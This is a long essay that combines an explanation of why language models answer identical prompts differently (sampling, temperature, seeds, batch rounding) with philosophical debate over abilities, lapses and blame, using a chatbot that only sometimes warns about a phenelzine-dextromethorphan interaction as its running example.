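# Probabilistic capacities and blame when an AI warns of a danger only some of the time

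## Why one model can warn of a danger in one answer and miss it in the next

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces an answer one small piece at a time, and in ordinary use each piece is chosen partly at random, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. These usually differ only in wording, but sometimes one answer mentions that a course of action is dangerous and the other doesn't. When people blame one another for an oversight, they usually ask whether the person could have noticed what they missed. That question has no obvious answer for a model that warns only some of the time, and the relevant work is spread across machine-learning engineering, the philosophy of ability and the theory of moral responsibility.

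Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she takes phenelzine and asks how to treat a cough with dextromethorphan. Phenelzine is an antidepressant and a monoamine oxidase inhibitor (MAOI), meaning that it blocks an enzyme that breaks down serotonin. Dextromethorphan, the cough suppressant in many over-the-counter remedies, slows the reabsorption of serotonin, so taking both can raise serotonin activity to a toxic level. Pfizer's prescribing information for Nardil, its brand of phenelzine, rules out the combination. *Severe Serotonin Syndrome With Acute Respiratory Failure Following Ayahuasca and Dextromethorphan Use* (Pack, Ellett and colleagues, 2026) describes the condition that can follow, serotonin syndrome, as involving an altered mental state, unstable blood pressure and temperature, and overactive muscles. The patient in that paper had drunk ayahuasca, a plant brew that contains MAOIs,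 but the paper also cites reports of the syndrome with phenelzine and ordinary doses of dextromethorphan, and deaths from dextromethorphan with MAOIs.

Suppose the same model receives the user's prompt 100 times, and 70 answers warn about the combination while 30 give a dose and some advice about honey and fluids (these counts are invented). Each answer is a *sample*, one output drawn for a given input, and the user sees only one. The question with its danger is an *item*. The probability that a single sample flags the danger is the *success rate*, p, estimated from these 100 samples at about 0.7.

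### From a prompt to an answer

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, set out the mechanism. A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. It takes the text so far and computes a raw score z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

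P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Every token gets a nonzero probability, tokens with higher scores get higher probabilities, and the probabilities sum to one. A separate routine, the decoder, then draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text. The computation then starts again on the longer text.

T is the temperature, a setting that governs how evenly the probability spreads. Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service system that has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

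| Next step | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate the case | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny the request | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1, this system looks up the order in about 64 per cent of runs and denies the request outright in about 2 per cent, even though the customer is identical in every run.

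A model computes each token from the text so far, so an early difference can grow. If an answer to the phenelzine user opens with "Before you take this", a warning will very likely follow. If it opens with "Adults usually take", dosage instructions are likely to follow. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The sum of those products over every answer that contains a warning is p, so the number 0.7 isn't stored anywhere in the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is also a sequence of sampled tokens, so a miss may begin long before the visible answer does.

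Lowering the temperature can remove the warnings altogether, even if the model usually gives them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the model has four possible opening words at temperature 1. The first has a probability of 0.30 and always leads to an answer without a warning. The others have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 and always lead to an answer with a warning. Sampling therefore gives a warning 70 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, the decoder takes the most probable token at each step, which engineers call greedy decoding, so this model opens with the first word every time and never warns. If one of the other words had been the most probable, the same change would have produced a warning every time. The success rate therefore depends on the settings as well as the model, and somebody at the developer or the deploying company chose those settings.

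The decoder takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that expands a starting value, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Each number falls between 0 and 1. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end along that interval and picks the token whose stretch contains the number. With the same seed, model, text and numerical conditions, it produces the same answer, token for token. An engineer who had logged all of these could therefore replay any of the 30 misses. Which answer a user gets is a matter of chance only in the sense that nothing in her question determines it.

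### Variation at temperature zero

Identical prompts often get different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, researchers gave an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

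The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that add the numbers split up their sums differently depending on the batch's size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other people's requests change the last digits of a model's scores, which can swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. The computation gives the same result whenever the server receives exactly the same set of requests, so Thinking Machines Lab rejected the popular explanation that the variation in this case comes from the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work. When the researchers substituted routines that add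 in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A test job took 42 seconds with the faster of their two deterministic versions, up from 26 with the standard software.

*Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports that SGLang, an open-source engine for running models, built on the lab's method. Still, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the batch effect as a continuing problem, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the processors also matter. The effects are largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the whole chain of thought that follows. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that rounding also matters above temperature zero, since it shifts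 the token probabilities themselves. For the phenelzine item, that shift is probably small compared with the effect of deliberate sampling. At temperature zero, however, rounding could decide between two nearly tied openings, so whether this user gets her warning may depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

### Three kinds of variation

So far the prompt has stayed the same. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how sensitive models are to phrasing, splits the variation in a model's correctness into three components, all of which apply to the drug example. The first is variation between samples of one item, which produces the 70 and the 30. The second is variation between wordings of one item, as when the user misspells "dextromethorphan" or asks more casually. The third is variation between items. A model may reliably warn about phenelzine with dextromethorphan but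 never about phenelzine with aged cheese, which Pfizer also tells patients to avoid in its document.

The first and last of these are easy to confuse in a test report. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates them with a standard identity. For a result that is either a warning (1) or a miss (0), with p(x) as the success rate on item x, it comes to:

total variance = Var[p(x)] + average of p(x)(1 − p(x))

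The left-hand term of the sum measures how much success rates differ between items, and the right-hand term measures how much the answers to a single item vary. For example, two models might answer the same ten drug questions, one with p = 0.7 on all ten and the other with p = 1 on seven and p = 0 on three. Both warn in 70 per cent of all answers and have a total variance of 0.21, but the first model's variance comes entirely from variation within items and the second's entirely from differences between them. A tester who asks each question once could see seven warnings and three misses from either model.

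Comparing answers across wordings also requires deciding which wordings count as the same item. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that variants of a prompt all measure the same thing, so the task, the inserted content and the form of the answer must stay constant. A variant that only adds a typing error meets this requirement, but "Can I take Mucinex DM with my Nardil?" arguably doesn't, because a correct warning also depends on information about what the two brands contain, and the model may miss the danger only because it lacks that information.

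Figures for the relative size of the three kinds are patchy. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), sampling within a single model accounted for 10 to 34 per cent of the variance in outputs, but creative tasks reward variety, unlike drug warnings. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that the stronger models of that year, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always gave the same answer to rephrased versions of a yes-or-no question, while the answers of Meta's weaker Llama 3.1 came closer to an even split between yes and no. *Brittlebench* ran each wording only once, so its results cannot separate the effect of wording from chance, and the paper describes its figure for wording as an upper bound.

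### Ability and lapse

Philosophers distinguish between specific and general abilities, which helps to sort these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player. When she stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball, she has the *specific ability* to serve, meaning that she can do it on this occasion, in the conditions as they are. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she still has the *general ability*, meaning that she can do this kind of thing whatever her current conditions, but she lacks the specific one. The phenelzine user gave the model the information it needed to flag the interaction when she named both drugs. Had she left out the phenelzine, a model with an excellent general ability to flag drug interactions would have had no specific ability to flag hers, and nobody would call its silence an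 oversight.

A *lapse* is a failure by an agent that had the ability to succeed on that occasion. A *stable gap* is an item, or a kind of item, on which the system fails in all or nearly all samples. The model that never warns about cheese has a stable gap there. How many samples it takes to establish a stable gap, and which measures of repeated success to use, are statistical questions. The 70 phenelzine warnings don't by themselves show that the 30 misses were lapses, because a lapse requires the ability to succeed on the occasion of the failure, and the warnings came on other occasions.

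How much those 70 prove depends on how general and specific abilities are related, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals. On the first, a specific ability is a general ability plus some further condition, such as an opportunity. The prompt gave the model the same opportunity all 100 times, so if it has the general ability, the misses look like lapses. On the second, a general ability consists in having the specific ability across a range of circumstances. We then can't use the general ability to infer what the model could do in a run that failed, and have to establish that directly. The first proposal also leaves room for doubt, because someone could count the unlucky draw among the circumstances. The draw might be like a missing racquet, which takes away a player's opportunity to serve, or like a serve hit into the net, which is a failed attempt. J. L. Austin's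 human example of the puzzle is a golfer who misses a short putt and insists that he could have holed it.

### Blame

*Culpability*, or blameworthiness, means deserving blame for an act or omission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually require that the agent had enough control over what she did and was suitably aware of what she was doing, including its moral significance and likely consequences. Oversights are hard cases for the awareness condition. Suppose a babysitter forgets that an infant has a food allergy and feeds her the wrong food. Some philosophers require conscious awareness at the time, so on their view the babysitter is not directly blameworthy. Others think a dormant belief in memory is enough. A third group asks whether she had the capacity to become aware, an approach that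 the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* labels capacitarian.

For capacitarians, then, it matters a great deal whether a miss is a lapse or part of a stable gap, because an agent with no capacity to notice the danger doesn't meet their condition for blame. On the strict view, a lapse excuses the agent unless it results from an earlier fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of blame derivative and gives the example of a pilot who begins take-off with the gust lock still engaged. She is to blame for doing so if she is to blame for not knowing that the lock was engaged.

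Philosophers dispute whether anyone can sensibly blame a present AI system. The entry on abilities reserves the word for agents (a glass has a disposition to break, not an ability) and concedes that the boundaries of agency are contentious and vague. A system must also be a morally responsible agent in general before it can be responsible for a particular thing. One can still ask what a miss rate of 30 per cent would imply about a system's culpability if it did qualify. Developers and deployers are people, so the question applies to them without that condition. They choose the temperature and decide how much to test the system before patients use it. Hydari and Iqbal advise organisations to measure success rates and failure modes across runs where they expect variation, because a single run is often insufficient evidence. A deployer who had tried the phenelzine prompt just once would have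 had a seven-in-ten chance of seeing a proper warning, and could then have released the system without knowing about the misses.

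## Austin's missed putt and the ability to do what one failed to do

Calling one of the 30 silent answers a lapse means claiming that the model could have warned in that very run. The standard philosophical example of such a claim is J. L. Austin's missed putt, which appears in a single footnote to his lecture *Ifs and Cans* (Austin, 1956). Austin, an Oxford philosopher who closely studied how people use ordinary words, asked in the lecture whether every "can" implies an unstated "if".

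Austin was criticizing a suggestion in G. E. Moore's *Ethics* that "I could have done it" means "I would have done it if I had chosen". Moore hoped to reconcile free will with determinism, the view that earlier causes settle everything that happens. Even a determinist can agree that a different choice would have led to a different act, because the choice would have been among the causes. On this reading, Moore could have walked a mile in 20 minutes that morning, though he hadn't, but he could not have run two miles in five minutes.

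Austin replied that in "I can if I choose", the ability doesn't depend on the choice. He tested this by comparing the sentence with "I panted if I ran", which implies that if I didn't pant, I didn't run, but doesn't imply that I panted. "I can if I choose" does imply that I can, and nobody would infer from it that if I can't, I don't choose to. Austin compared it to "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", where the biscuits are there whether you want them or not.

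Replacing choosing with trying gives a better candidate, which philosophers call the simple conditional analysis:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried.

This analysis gives the right result for Moore's walker, who would have managed the mile if he had tried but would have failed at the two-mile run. Austin granted it some plausibility in the body of the lecture, but challenged it in the footnote about the missed putt.

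### The footnote

Austin misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. On the simple conditional analysis, he could have holed it only if he would have holed it had he tried. He did try, and he missed, so it is false that he would have holed it had he tried. The analysis therefore implies that he couldn't have holed it, which Austin disputes.

Austin claims that he could have holed the putt in "conditions as they precisely were". A defender might say that he would have holed it if the green had been a little smoother, and Austin accepts that this may be true, but it isn't his claim. "I can hole it this time" isn't a prediction either, because he may try, miss and still be convinced that he could have done it. He thinks further experiments may confirm that belief.

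Austin then considers the objection that if he tried his hardest and still missed, something must have caused the miss and made him unable to succeed. He answers that this argument relies on a modern belief in science, according to which everything has an explanation. According to the older beliefs built into the word "can", a human ability is liable to fail now and then for no reason, though he wonders in brackets whether bad luck and bad form are sometimes reasons.

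Austin's example is a strong argument about meaning. A golfer can say "I tried, I missed, and I could have holed it" without contradicting himself, so "could have" doesn't mean "would have if I had tried". The example is weaker as an argument about abilities, because the golfer might be consistent and still be wrong that he could have holed the putt.

Elsewhere in the lecture, Austin discusses his colleague Nowell-Smith, who asked how we could establish that a man who read *Persuasion* in bed last night could have read *Emma*. We would have to show that he had managed similar tasks often enough to rule out a fluke, and that nothing prevented him on this occasion. Austin accepts this for the sake of argument. A decent golfer who says he could have holed a putt he missed can easily supply the first kind of evidence by holing more short putts. The second is harder to supply, because anyone who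 thinks that some cause made him miss will say that something did prevent him.

### Did he have only the general ability?

*Graded Abilities and Action Fragility* (Storrs-Fox 2023) reports that Alan White and Bernard Berofsky reject Austin's claim that he was able to hole the putt on that occasion. On their reading, he had only the general ability to hole putts on relevantly similar occasions, and we are inclined to credit him with the specific ability too because we confuse the two. Storrs-Fox illustrates the distinction with the tennis champion Rafael Nadal, who has the general ability to play tennis when he is ill in bed but lacks the specific ability. For White and Berofsky, the golfer also lacked the specific ability during his stroke, although nobody can identify what deprived him of it.

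The legal philosopher Tony Honoré, in *Can and Can't* (1964), also distinguished a general "can" from a particular one, and tied the particular one to the result of trying. In the particular sense, someone who tried to do something could do it if and only if they succeeded. We sometimes talk this way. "I couldn't open the jar" normally reports a failed attempt, and it would be odd to reply that the speaker may have been able to open it all along.

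This reading makes the particular "can" easy to check, but once a person has tried, saying that she could or couldn't do it adds nothing to saying that she did or didn't. It implies that a professional and a beginner who miss the same putt were equally unable to hole it, and that only their general abilities differ. It also implies that no failed attempt can be a lapse, because the failure itself rules out the specific ability.

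That last result bears on blame because many philosophers accept the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for something she did only if she could have done otherwise. Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, explains that this "could" refers to specific ability. If the principle is right and Honoré's particular "can" captures specific ability, then a surgeon who tries to clamp an artery and fumbles is not responsible for the fumble, however skilled she is. We could blame her only for something else, such as operating while tired. Austin's reading removes this automatic excuse, but it doesn't make her blameworthy. Storrs-Fox describes people whose very slightly fallible abilities fail them, and argues that they aren't responsible for the result even though they could have avoided it.

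A distinction from legal theory weakens the inference from failure to inability. In *Obligations and Outcomes in the Law of Torts*, Gardner (2001) separates the capacity to perform from the capacity to guarantee performance. He was discussing duties that a person can meet only by succeeding, which some writers think nobody has the capacity to meet. The distinction also applies to the putt. Austin's miss proves that he couldn't guarantee holing it, but showing that he couldn't hole it takes a further argument.

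Storrs-Fox counts Alfred Mele, Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Maria Alvarez among those who agree with Austin. Mele thinks of abilities as more or less reliable, so we should expect an occasional miss from an ability that isn't perfectly reliable. Vihvelin and Fara analyse abilities as dispositions, like fragility and solubility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a glass may be fragile without being broken, just as a person may be able to raise an arm that she isn't raising. This comparison doesn't quite fit the putt, because the golfer has swung at the ball, while the glass may simply be sitting on a shelf. A closer match is a fragile glass that happens to survive being dropped, which most people would say was still fragile when it hit the floor.

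### Mistakes as exercises of an ability

David Heering (2024) points out in *Failure and Success in Agency* that we bungle much of what we do. We spill water, drop things that people throw to us and misremember lines. He argues that we can understand these mistakes only as subpar exercises of the ability to do the thing properly. He therefore rejects the view, tempting to many philosophers, that a person exercises an ability only if she succeeds. That view implies that a golfer who misses a putt hasn't exercised his ability to hole putts. Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, had already developed a theory of fallible capacities to explain mistakes in performance.

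Someone who has never learned a poem can fail to recite it, but she can't misremember its lines. Misremembering requires knowing the poem to some extent, so it is evidence for the ability to recite it. If a missed putt is like a misremembered line, Austin was using his ability when he missed, but using it badly.

White and Berofsky could accept most of this and say that the golfer made poor use of his general ability but still lacked the ability to hole that particular putt. Heering's argument does make their position harder to defend, because the comparison with Nadal no longer fits. Nadal isn't serving at all when he is in bed, whereas the golfer did putt and missed.

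*The irrational failure to act* defends the view that rationality requires us to exercise our fallible abilities but not to succeed. By that standard, a golfer who lines up the putt carefully and misses hasn't been irrational, though he can be sorry about the miss.

### One silent answer, read both ways

On Austin's reading, we can at least say of any one of the 30 misses that the model could have warned the phenelzine user in that run. The other 99 samples serve as the further experiments, and the 70 warnings among them are very unlikely to be a fluke. The miss was then a lapse. On White and Berofsky's reading, the 70 warnings establish only a general ability to flag this interaction. The model lacked the specific ability in the silent run, so by definition the miss wasn't a lapse.

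This dispute matters for blame, but not for deciding whether the system is safe enough, since both sides accept that about three users in ten get no warning. If a capacitarian requires only a general capacity to become aware of the danger, the model has it on either reading, but if she requires the capacity to become aware of it on the particular occasion, the model could have that only on Austin's reading.

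The comparison with golf assumes that the silent run contained a failed attempt to warn, but it isn't obvious what counts as trying for a model. The simple conditional analysis can imply either that the model could have warned or that it couldn't, depending on what we count as an attempt. If every answer to a medical question is an attempt to answer safely, the miss is like the putt, and the analysis implies that the model couldn't have warned. If the model tries only when its written reasoning checks the two drugs against each other, the silent run may have contained no attempt. In that case, if the model always warns after checking, the analysis implies that it could have warned.

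The second verdict also runs into an old problem for the analysis. Keith Lehrer imagined someone, whom Storrs-Fox calls Celia, with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls because they remind her of blood. She would take one if she tried, but the aversion makes her unable to try, so she can't take one. The simple conditional analysis wrongly implies that she can. Christopher Peacocke repaired it by requiring a close possible situation in which the person does try. We would likewise need to know whether a check by the model was a realistic possibility in that run. It probably was if checks appear in most samples of the same prompt. But if they appear only after a user asks for one, the claim that the model would have warned had it checked does little to show that it could have given the warning.

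Heering's account gives another way to separate the misses. An answer that raises the question of serotonin and then wrongly concludes that the two drugs are safe together looks like a bungled check, much as a misremembered line is a bungled recitation. An answer that discusses only the dose and the honey shows no sign of a check. Calling the second answer a subpar exercise of the ability to spot interactions takes more argument, since a model without that ability would also fail to mention the interaction.

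Austin might not have wanted to use "could" of a model in the full sense. Discussing Moore's example "The ship could have gone faster", he remarked that we don't seriously credit inanimate objects with free will. He thought the "could" was perhaps justified only because we readily see that the free will in question is that of the officers who might have opened the throttle. By analogy, "the model could have warned her" would be shorthand for a claim about people. Someone at the deploying company could have instructed the model to check every drug the user mentions, or chosen a different temperature. They had both the skill and the opportunity, which together make up Austin's "all-in" sense of "can". If they never tried, Honoré's test doesn't count against them either.

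### The seed objection

Austin insists on conditions "as they precisely were", which creates a special difficulty for a language model. The conditions of the run in which the model gave no warning include its random seed. If the seed and everything else stay the same, the decoder can only repeat the same answer, so it seems to follow that the model could not have warned in those conditions.

An engineer could demonstrate this by replaying the silent run 100 times with the logged seed, which produces no warnings, and then sending the same prompt 100 times with fresh seeds, which produces about 70. Both tests look like the further experiments Austin had in mind, but they give different results. A golfer can perform only the second kind, because his grip and the tremor in his hands vary slightly with every putt. His later successes therefore don't show that he could have holed the first putt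 with everything exactly the same. Austin's footnote was always ambiguous on this point, but no experiment on a golf course could reveal the ambiguity.

The model's failure also has a reason, though Austin thought a failure need not have one. The random number used to pick the opening word fell in the range assigned to a bad one. Austin left open, in brackets, whether that counts as a reason or merely as bad luck.

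One reply appeals to physical chance. If the server takes its random seed from a device that measures quantum noise, and nothing earlier determines the reading, then just before the reading a warning was possible with all the facts as they were. People may be in a similar position, since Storrs-Fox, following Chandra Sripada, mentions randomness in neural processes as one source of human error. Rounding differences on a busy server don't support this reply, because they have ordinary causes in other users' requests.

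This reply makes the model's abilities depend on something that seems irrelevant to them. Two companies might run the same model with the same settings and each get 70 warnings in 100 runs, one using the quantum device and the other working through a stored list of seeds. The reply implies that only the first company's model could have warned in its silent runs, even though the second company's model is just as good at spotting drug interactions.

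Timing is also a problem. Once the seed is set, the answer is fixed, so any ability to warn must belong to an earlier moment. In Storrs-Fox's example, Laura punches Al. Ten milliseconds before her fist lands, she can no longer stop, but she is still to blame because she could have held back 300 milliseconds before it landed. He adds that a defender of the principle can set aside an earlier moment if the agent couldn't reasonably have foreseen then what her actions might lead to. The server may have taken its seed before the user's question arrived, when the model could not have foreseen any danger.

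The other reply is open to compatibilists, who hold that a person can be able to do otherwise even if determinism is true. They deny that "could have" requires us to hold every fact fixed. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, notes that Austin never made clear whether his all-in "can" requires this. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, describes the modal analysis, a standard theory that doesn't require it. On this theory, a person is able to do something if she does it in at least one of the relevant possible situations, which generally keep her intrinsic properties as they are. We might then hold fixed the model, the prompt and the temperature, and let the seed vary. Some of the runs contain a warning, so the model could have warned.

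Whether the seed may vary depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, the seed is external, because separate software supplies it. If the agent is the whole deployed system, the state of the random number generator is one of its intrinsic properties, and holding that fixed brings the objection back. The golfer's case is harder, since the tremor in his hands is certainly part of him. To maintain that he could have made the putt in a deterministic world, a compatibilist would have to hold fixed only his lasting traits, such as his skill and eyesight, and let momentary fluctuations vary. That rule seems reasonable, and it lets the seed vary whether the agent is the model or the whole system.

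White and Berofsky have a good answer to this. An ability that we assess by varying the seed covers a range of circumstances, and they never denied that the golfer or the model had an ability of that kind. The range is narrow, but Kittle allows for narrow general abilities. He describes a man who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to one particular song, and he classes this ability as general because the man has it even when no music is playing. The ability to warn about these two drugs, in reply to this prompt, at this temperature and with any seed, is much narrower than being good at drug interactions, but it still covers more than a single run.

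Austin would probably not have accepted the compatibilist's help. He called determinism a name for nothing clear, but he also said, near the end of the lecture, that it appears inconsistent with what we ordinarily say about what people could have done. Philosophers who accept that help have to decide how much success to require. The modal analysis requires only one relevant situation in which the agent succeeds, so a model that warned under one random seed in a million would pass, as would one that warned under 70 in 100.

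## Whether a single success proves an ability

Suppose a weaker model receives the phenelzine prompt 1,000 times and warns the user once (these figures are invented too). On the modal analysis, that one warning means the model was able to warn in every run, provided we let the seed vary. Many philosophers find this far too generous. Some would deny that the model was able to warn even in the run where it did, because the warning looks like a fluke. But it sounds odd to say that the model did something it wasn't able to do.

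The disagreement is about two principles. One is *Success*:

If S tries to do A and does A, then S is able to do A.

The other is *Control*:

If S is able to do A, then doing A is under S's control.

*Chance, Ability, and Control* (Mandelkern 2024) shows how Success and Control conflict. Susie, an uncoordinated five-year-old, throws a dart at the bullseye and hits it by pure luck. Success implies that she was able to hit it, and Control then implies that hitting it was under her control, which it plainly wasn't. Anyone who accepts that flukes happen therefore has to give up one of the two principles.

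Both principles are about specific abilities. One bullseye doesn't make Susie generally able to hit bullseyes. For the principles to conflict, control must also mean more than deciding whether to throw, even though that decision gives Susie more control over where her dart lands than she has over whether it rained yesterday.

The simplest argument for Success is that denying it leads to sentences that sound contradictory, such as "Susie might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but she can't hit it."

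### Kenny's cards

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 that flukes don't show ability. He could never remember whether "seize" was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and got it right about half the time. He claimed that whenever he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly even though he couldn't spell it.

His best-known example uses a pack of cards. In Mandelkern's version, Alice shuffles a standard pack, places it face down and will draw a card at 3 pm without looking. She needs a heart or a club to win a game, so she is trying for a red card and also trying for a black one. The argument against Success then runs as follows:

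1. Alice will draw a red card or a black card.
2. If she draws a red card, she will have tried to draw one and succeeded, so by Success she can draw a red card.
3. If she draws a black card, then by the same reasoning she can draw a black card.
4. Therefore, either she can draw a red card or she can draw a black card.
5. But she can do neither, because she has no control over the colour.

The pack guarantees that premise 1 is true, and steps 2 to 4 rely only on Success and ordinary logic. Anyone who accepts premise 5 therefore has a strong reason to reject Success.

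Boylan gives an example that makes the conclusion look worse. He imagines a bad darts player who never misses the board completely, and divides the board into a million numbered regions. The player will certainly hit one of them, so Success implies that there is a particular region he can hit. That is hard to believe of someone who often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top.

### Before and after the throw

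Boylan rejects Success, but he notices that our judgements change once the dart has landed. If a terrible player hits the bullseye and says "So I was able to hit it on that throw", we have to concede the point. It also sounds absurd to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will." That suggests "can't" implies "won't", which in standard logic is equivalent to Success.

He reconciles these judgements by adding a third truth value. Before someone tosses a fair coin, we might think that "It will land heads" is neither true nor false but indeterminate. Boylan applies this idea to what a person can do:

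- "S can do A" is true if at least one option open to S would settle that S does A.
- It is false if every option would settle that S doesn't do A.
- Otherwise it is indeterminate.

An expert can hit the bullseye if one of the shots available to her never fails. A player can't if every throw available to her would miss the board. If a player's better shots might or might not hit the bullseye, it is indeterminate whether she can hit it. Alice is in this last position with each colour, so step 4 of Kenny's argument isn't true even though premise 1 is. Success fails because it can take us from a true premise to an indeterminate conclusion, though never to a false one. "Can't" still implies "won't", because if every option rules out a bullseye, there won't be one.

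After the throw, the result is settled. The player took one of his options and it led to a bullseye, so it is now true that he was able to hit it.

Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, doubts this evidence about the past. "She was able to hit the bullseye" often means only that she managed to hit it, a pattern linguists call an actuality entailment. If we hear the sentence that way, our willingness to say it of a lucky player is weak evidence about ability. This matters here because accusations of lapse are always about the past.

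### Three ways to require control

In *Agential Free Choice*, Fusco (2020) treats an ability as a possible guarantee. S can do A only if there is a possible course of events in which S does A and S's powers ensure it. To represent imperfect skill, she imagines a dartboard that is a long row of numbered tiles and a player with a margin of error, the greatest possible distance between the tile he aims at and the tile he hits. If the margin is one, a dart aimed at tile 6 may land on 5 or 7. No matter where he aims, he can't guarantee that he will hit an even number, so he isn't able to hit one, even if he often does. He is able to hit a positive number, because he can guarantee it by aiming at tile 2 or higher.

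Fusco also imagines someone about to flip a fair coin who says that he can flip it so it lands heads or he can flip it so it lands tails, but that he has no idea which. She thinks he should admit that he isn't able to do either, though either might happen. On this account, people are able to do something only if they have what Gardner called the capacity to guarantee performance. That excludes good golfers as well as lucky children, because even a golfer who holes 95 per cent of his short putts can't guarantee the next one.

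Willer (2021) proposes a less demanding condition in *Two puzzles about ability can*. As Mandelkern reports the proposal, being able to do something means having a good chance of succeeding if one tries. Susie's chance is far too small, but the golfer's is presumably good enough. Proportional accounts of ability, which count how often an agent succeeds across relevant situations, are similar.

Santorio treats the condition as a presupposition, something a sentence takes for granted, usually even when negated. "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both take for granted that Clem won. According to Santorio, "S is able to do A" asserts only that S might do A, but it presupposes that if S does A, some state of S will be causally sufficient for the result, given suitable background conditions. An expert's intention to throw is sufficient for a hit if nobody jogs her arm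 and there is no gust of wind, whereas a beginner also needs luck.

This proposal explains why both "Ava is able to win the lottery" and "Ava is unable to win the lottery" sound wrong when she holds one ticket in a fair draw. Neither is properly true or false, because nothing about Ava decides the result. In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio develops this into the requirement that whether S does A must depend on S's own features. He imagines a mediocre darts player whose magician friend will guide his dart to the target by a spell. The player can't miss, but Santorio says there is a natural reading on which he still isn't able to hit the target, since nothing about him makes the difference. Santorio doesn't restrict ability to agents, since we also say that steel is able to withstand a certain pressure and that an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions to certain equations.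 On his account, we can therefore ask what a language model is able to do without first deciding whether it is an agent.

Santorio also offers an argument against Success. If Success were valid, "If Maria will hit the target out of sheer luck, she is able to hit it" would be a truth of logic, but it sounds wrong. In an earlier draft of his paper, Mandelkern (2023) replied that many truths of logic are odd to say, and that he was somewhat inclined to think this was one of them.

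### The chance that Susie can do it

Mandelkern once defended something close to Control. In a 2017 paper, he, Ginger Schultheis and Boylan described ability claims as a kind of hypothetical guarantee. Mandelkern changed his mind after considering how probable such claims seem.

Suppose that Susie hits the bullseye about once in every thousand throws and will throw at 3 pm. Mandelkern thinks the chance that she will be able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm is obviously 0.1 per cent. If ability required a guarantee or a good chance of success, the chance would be zero, because we know that she has neither. The modal analysis also gives the wrong answer, 100 per cent, because we know that a bullseye is possible.

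A presupposition doesn't produce the right probability either. In Mandelkern's comparison, someone asks how likely Liam is to miss another rent payment, which presupposes that he has already missed one. If he has always paid, the question makes no sense, or at best the answer is zero. Santorio's account implies that the question about Susie should seem equally defective, but it seems sensible.

To test whether people are just giving the chance that Susie *will* hit the bullseye, Mandelkern makes it uncertain whether she throws at all. If the chance that she throws is 50 per cent, the chance that she will hit the bullseye falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance that she *can* hit it still seems to be 0.1 per cent. In a similar example, Ginger is a basketball player who makes 10 per cent of her free throws and has a 20 per cent chance of coming on to take one. The chance that she will score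 is 2 per cent, but if a coach asks for the chance that she can score, the right answer is 10 per cent.

The argument for Success then uses the law that if one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In Mandelkern's examples, "S is able to do A" is always at least as probable as "S tries to do A and succeeds". Success would explain this. It also gives him a reply to Kenny. The chance that Alice can draw a red card seems to be 50 per cent, and likewise for a black one, so premise 5 is wrong. One of the two claims is true, but we can't properly assert either because we don't know which one is true.

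This evidence consists of Mandelkern's own intuitions, informal polling and the judgements of a few speakers of Hindi and French. He describes some of the English judgements about the past as marginal. The law of probability doesn't prove Success either, because other theories could explain the same pattern. His argument against Control is stronger, because it relies only on the judgement that Susie *might* be able to hit the bullseye. Anyone who thinks ability requires substantial control has to call that judgement false.

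### A revised conditional analysis

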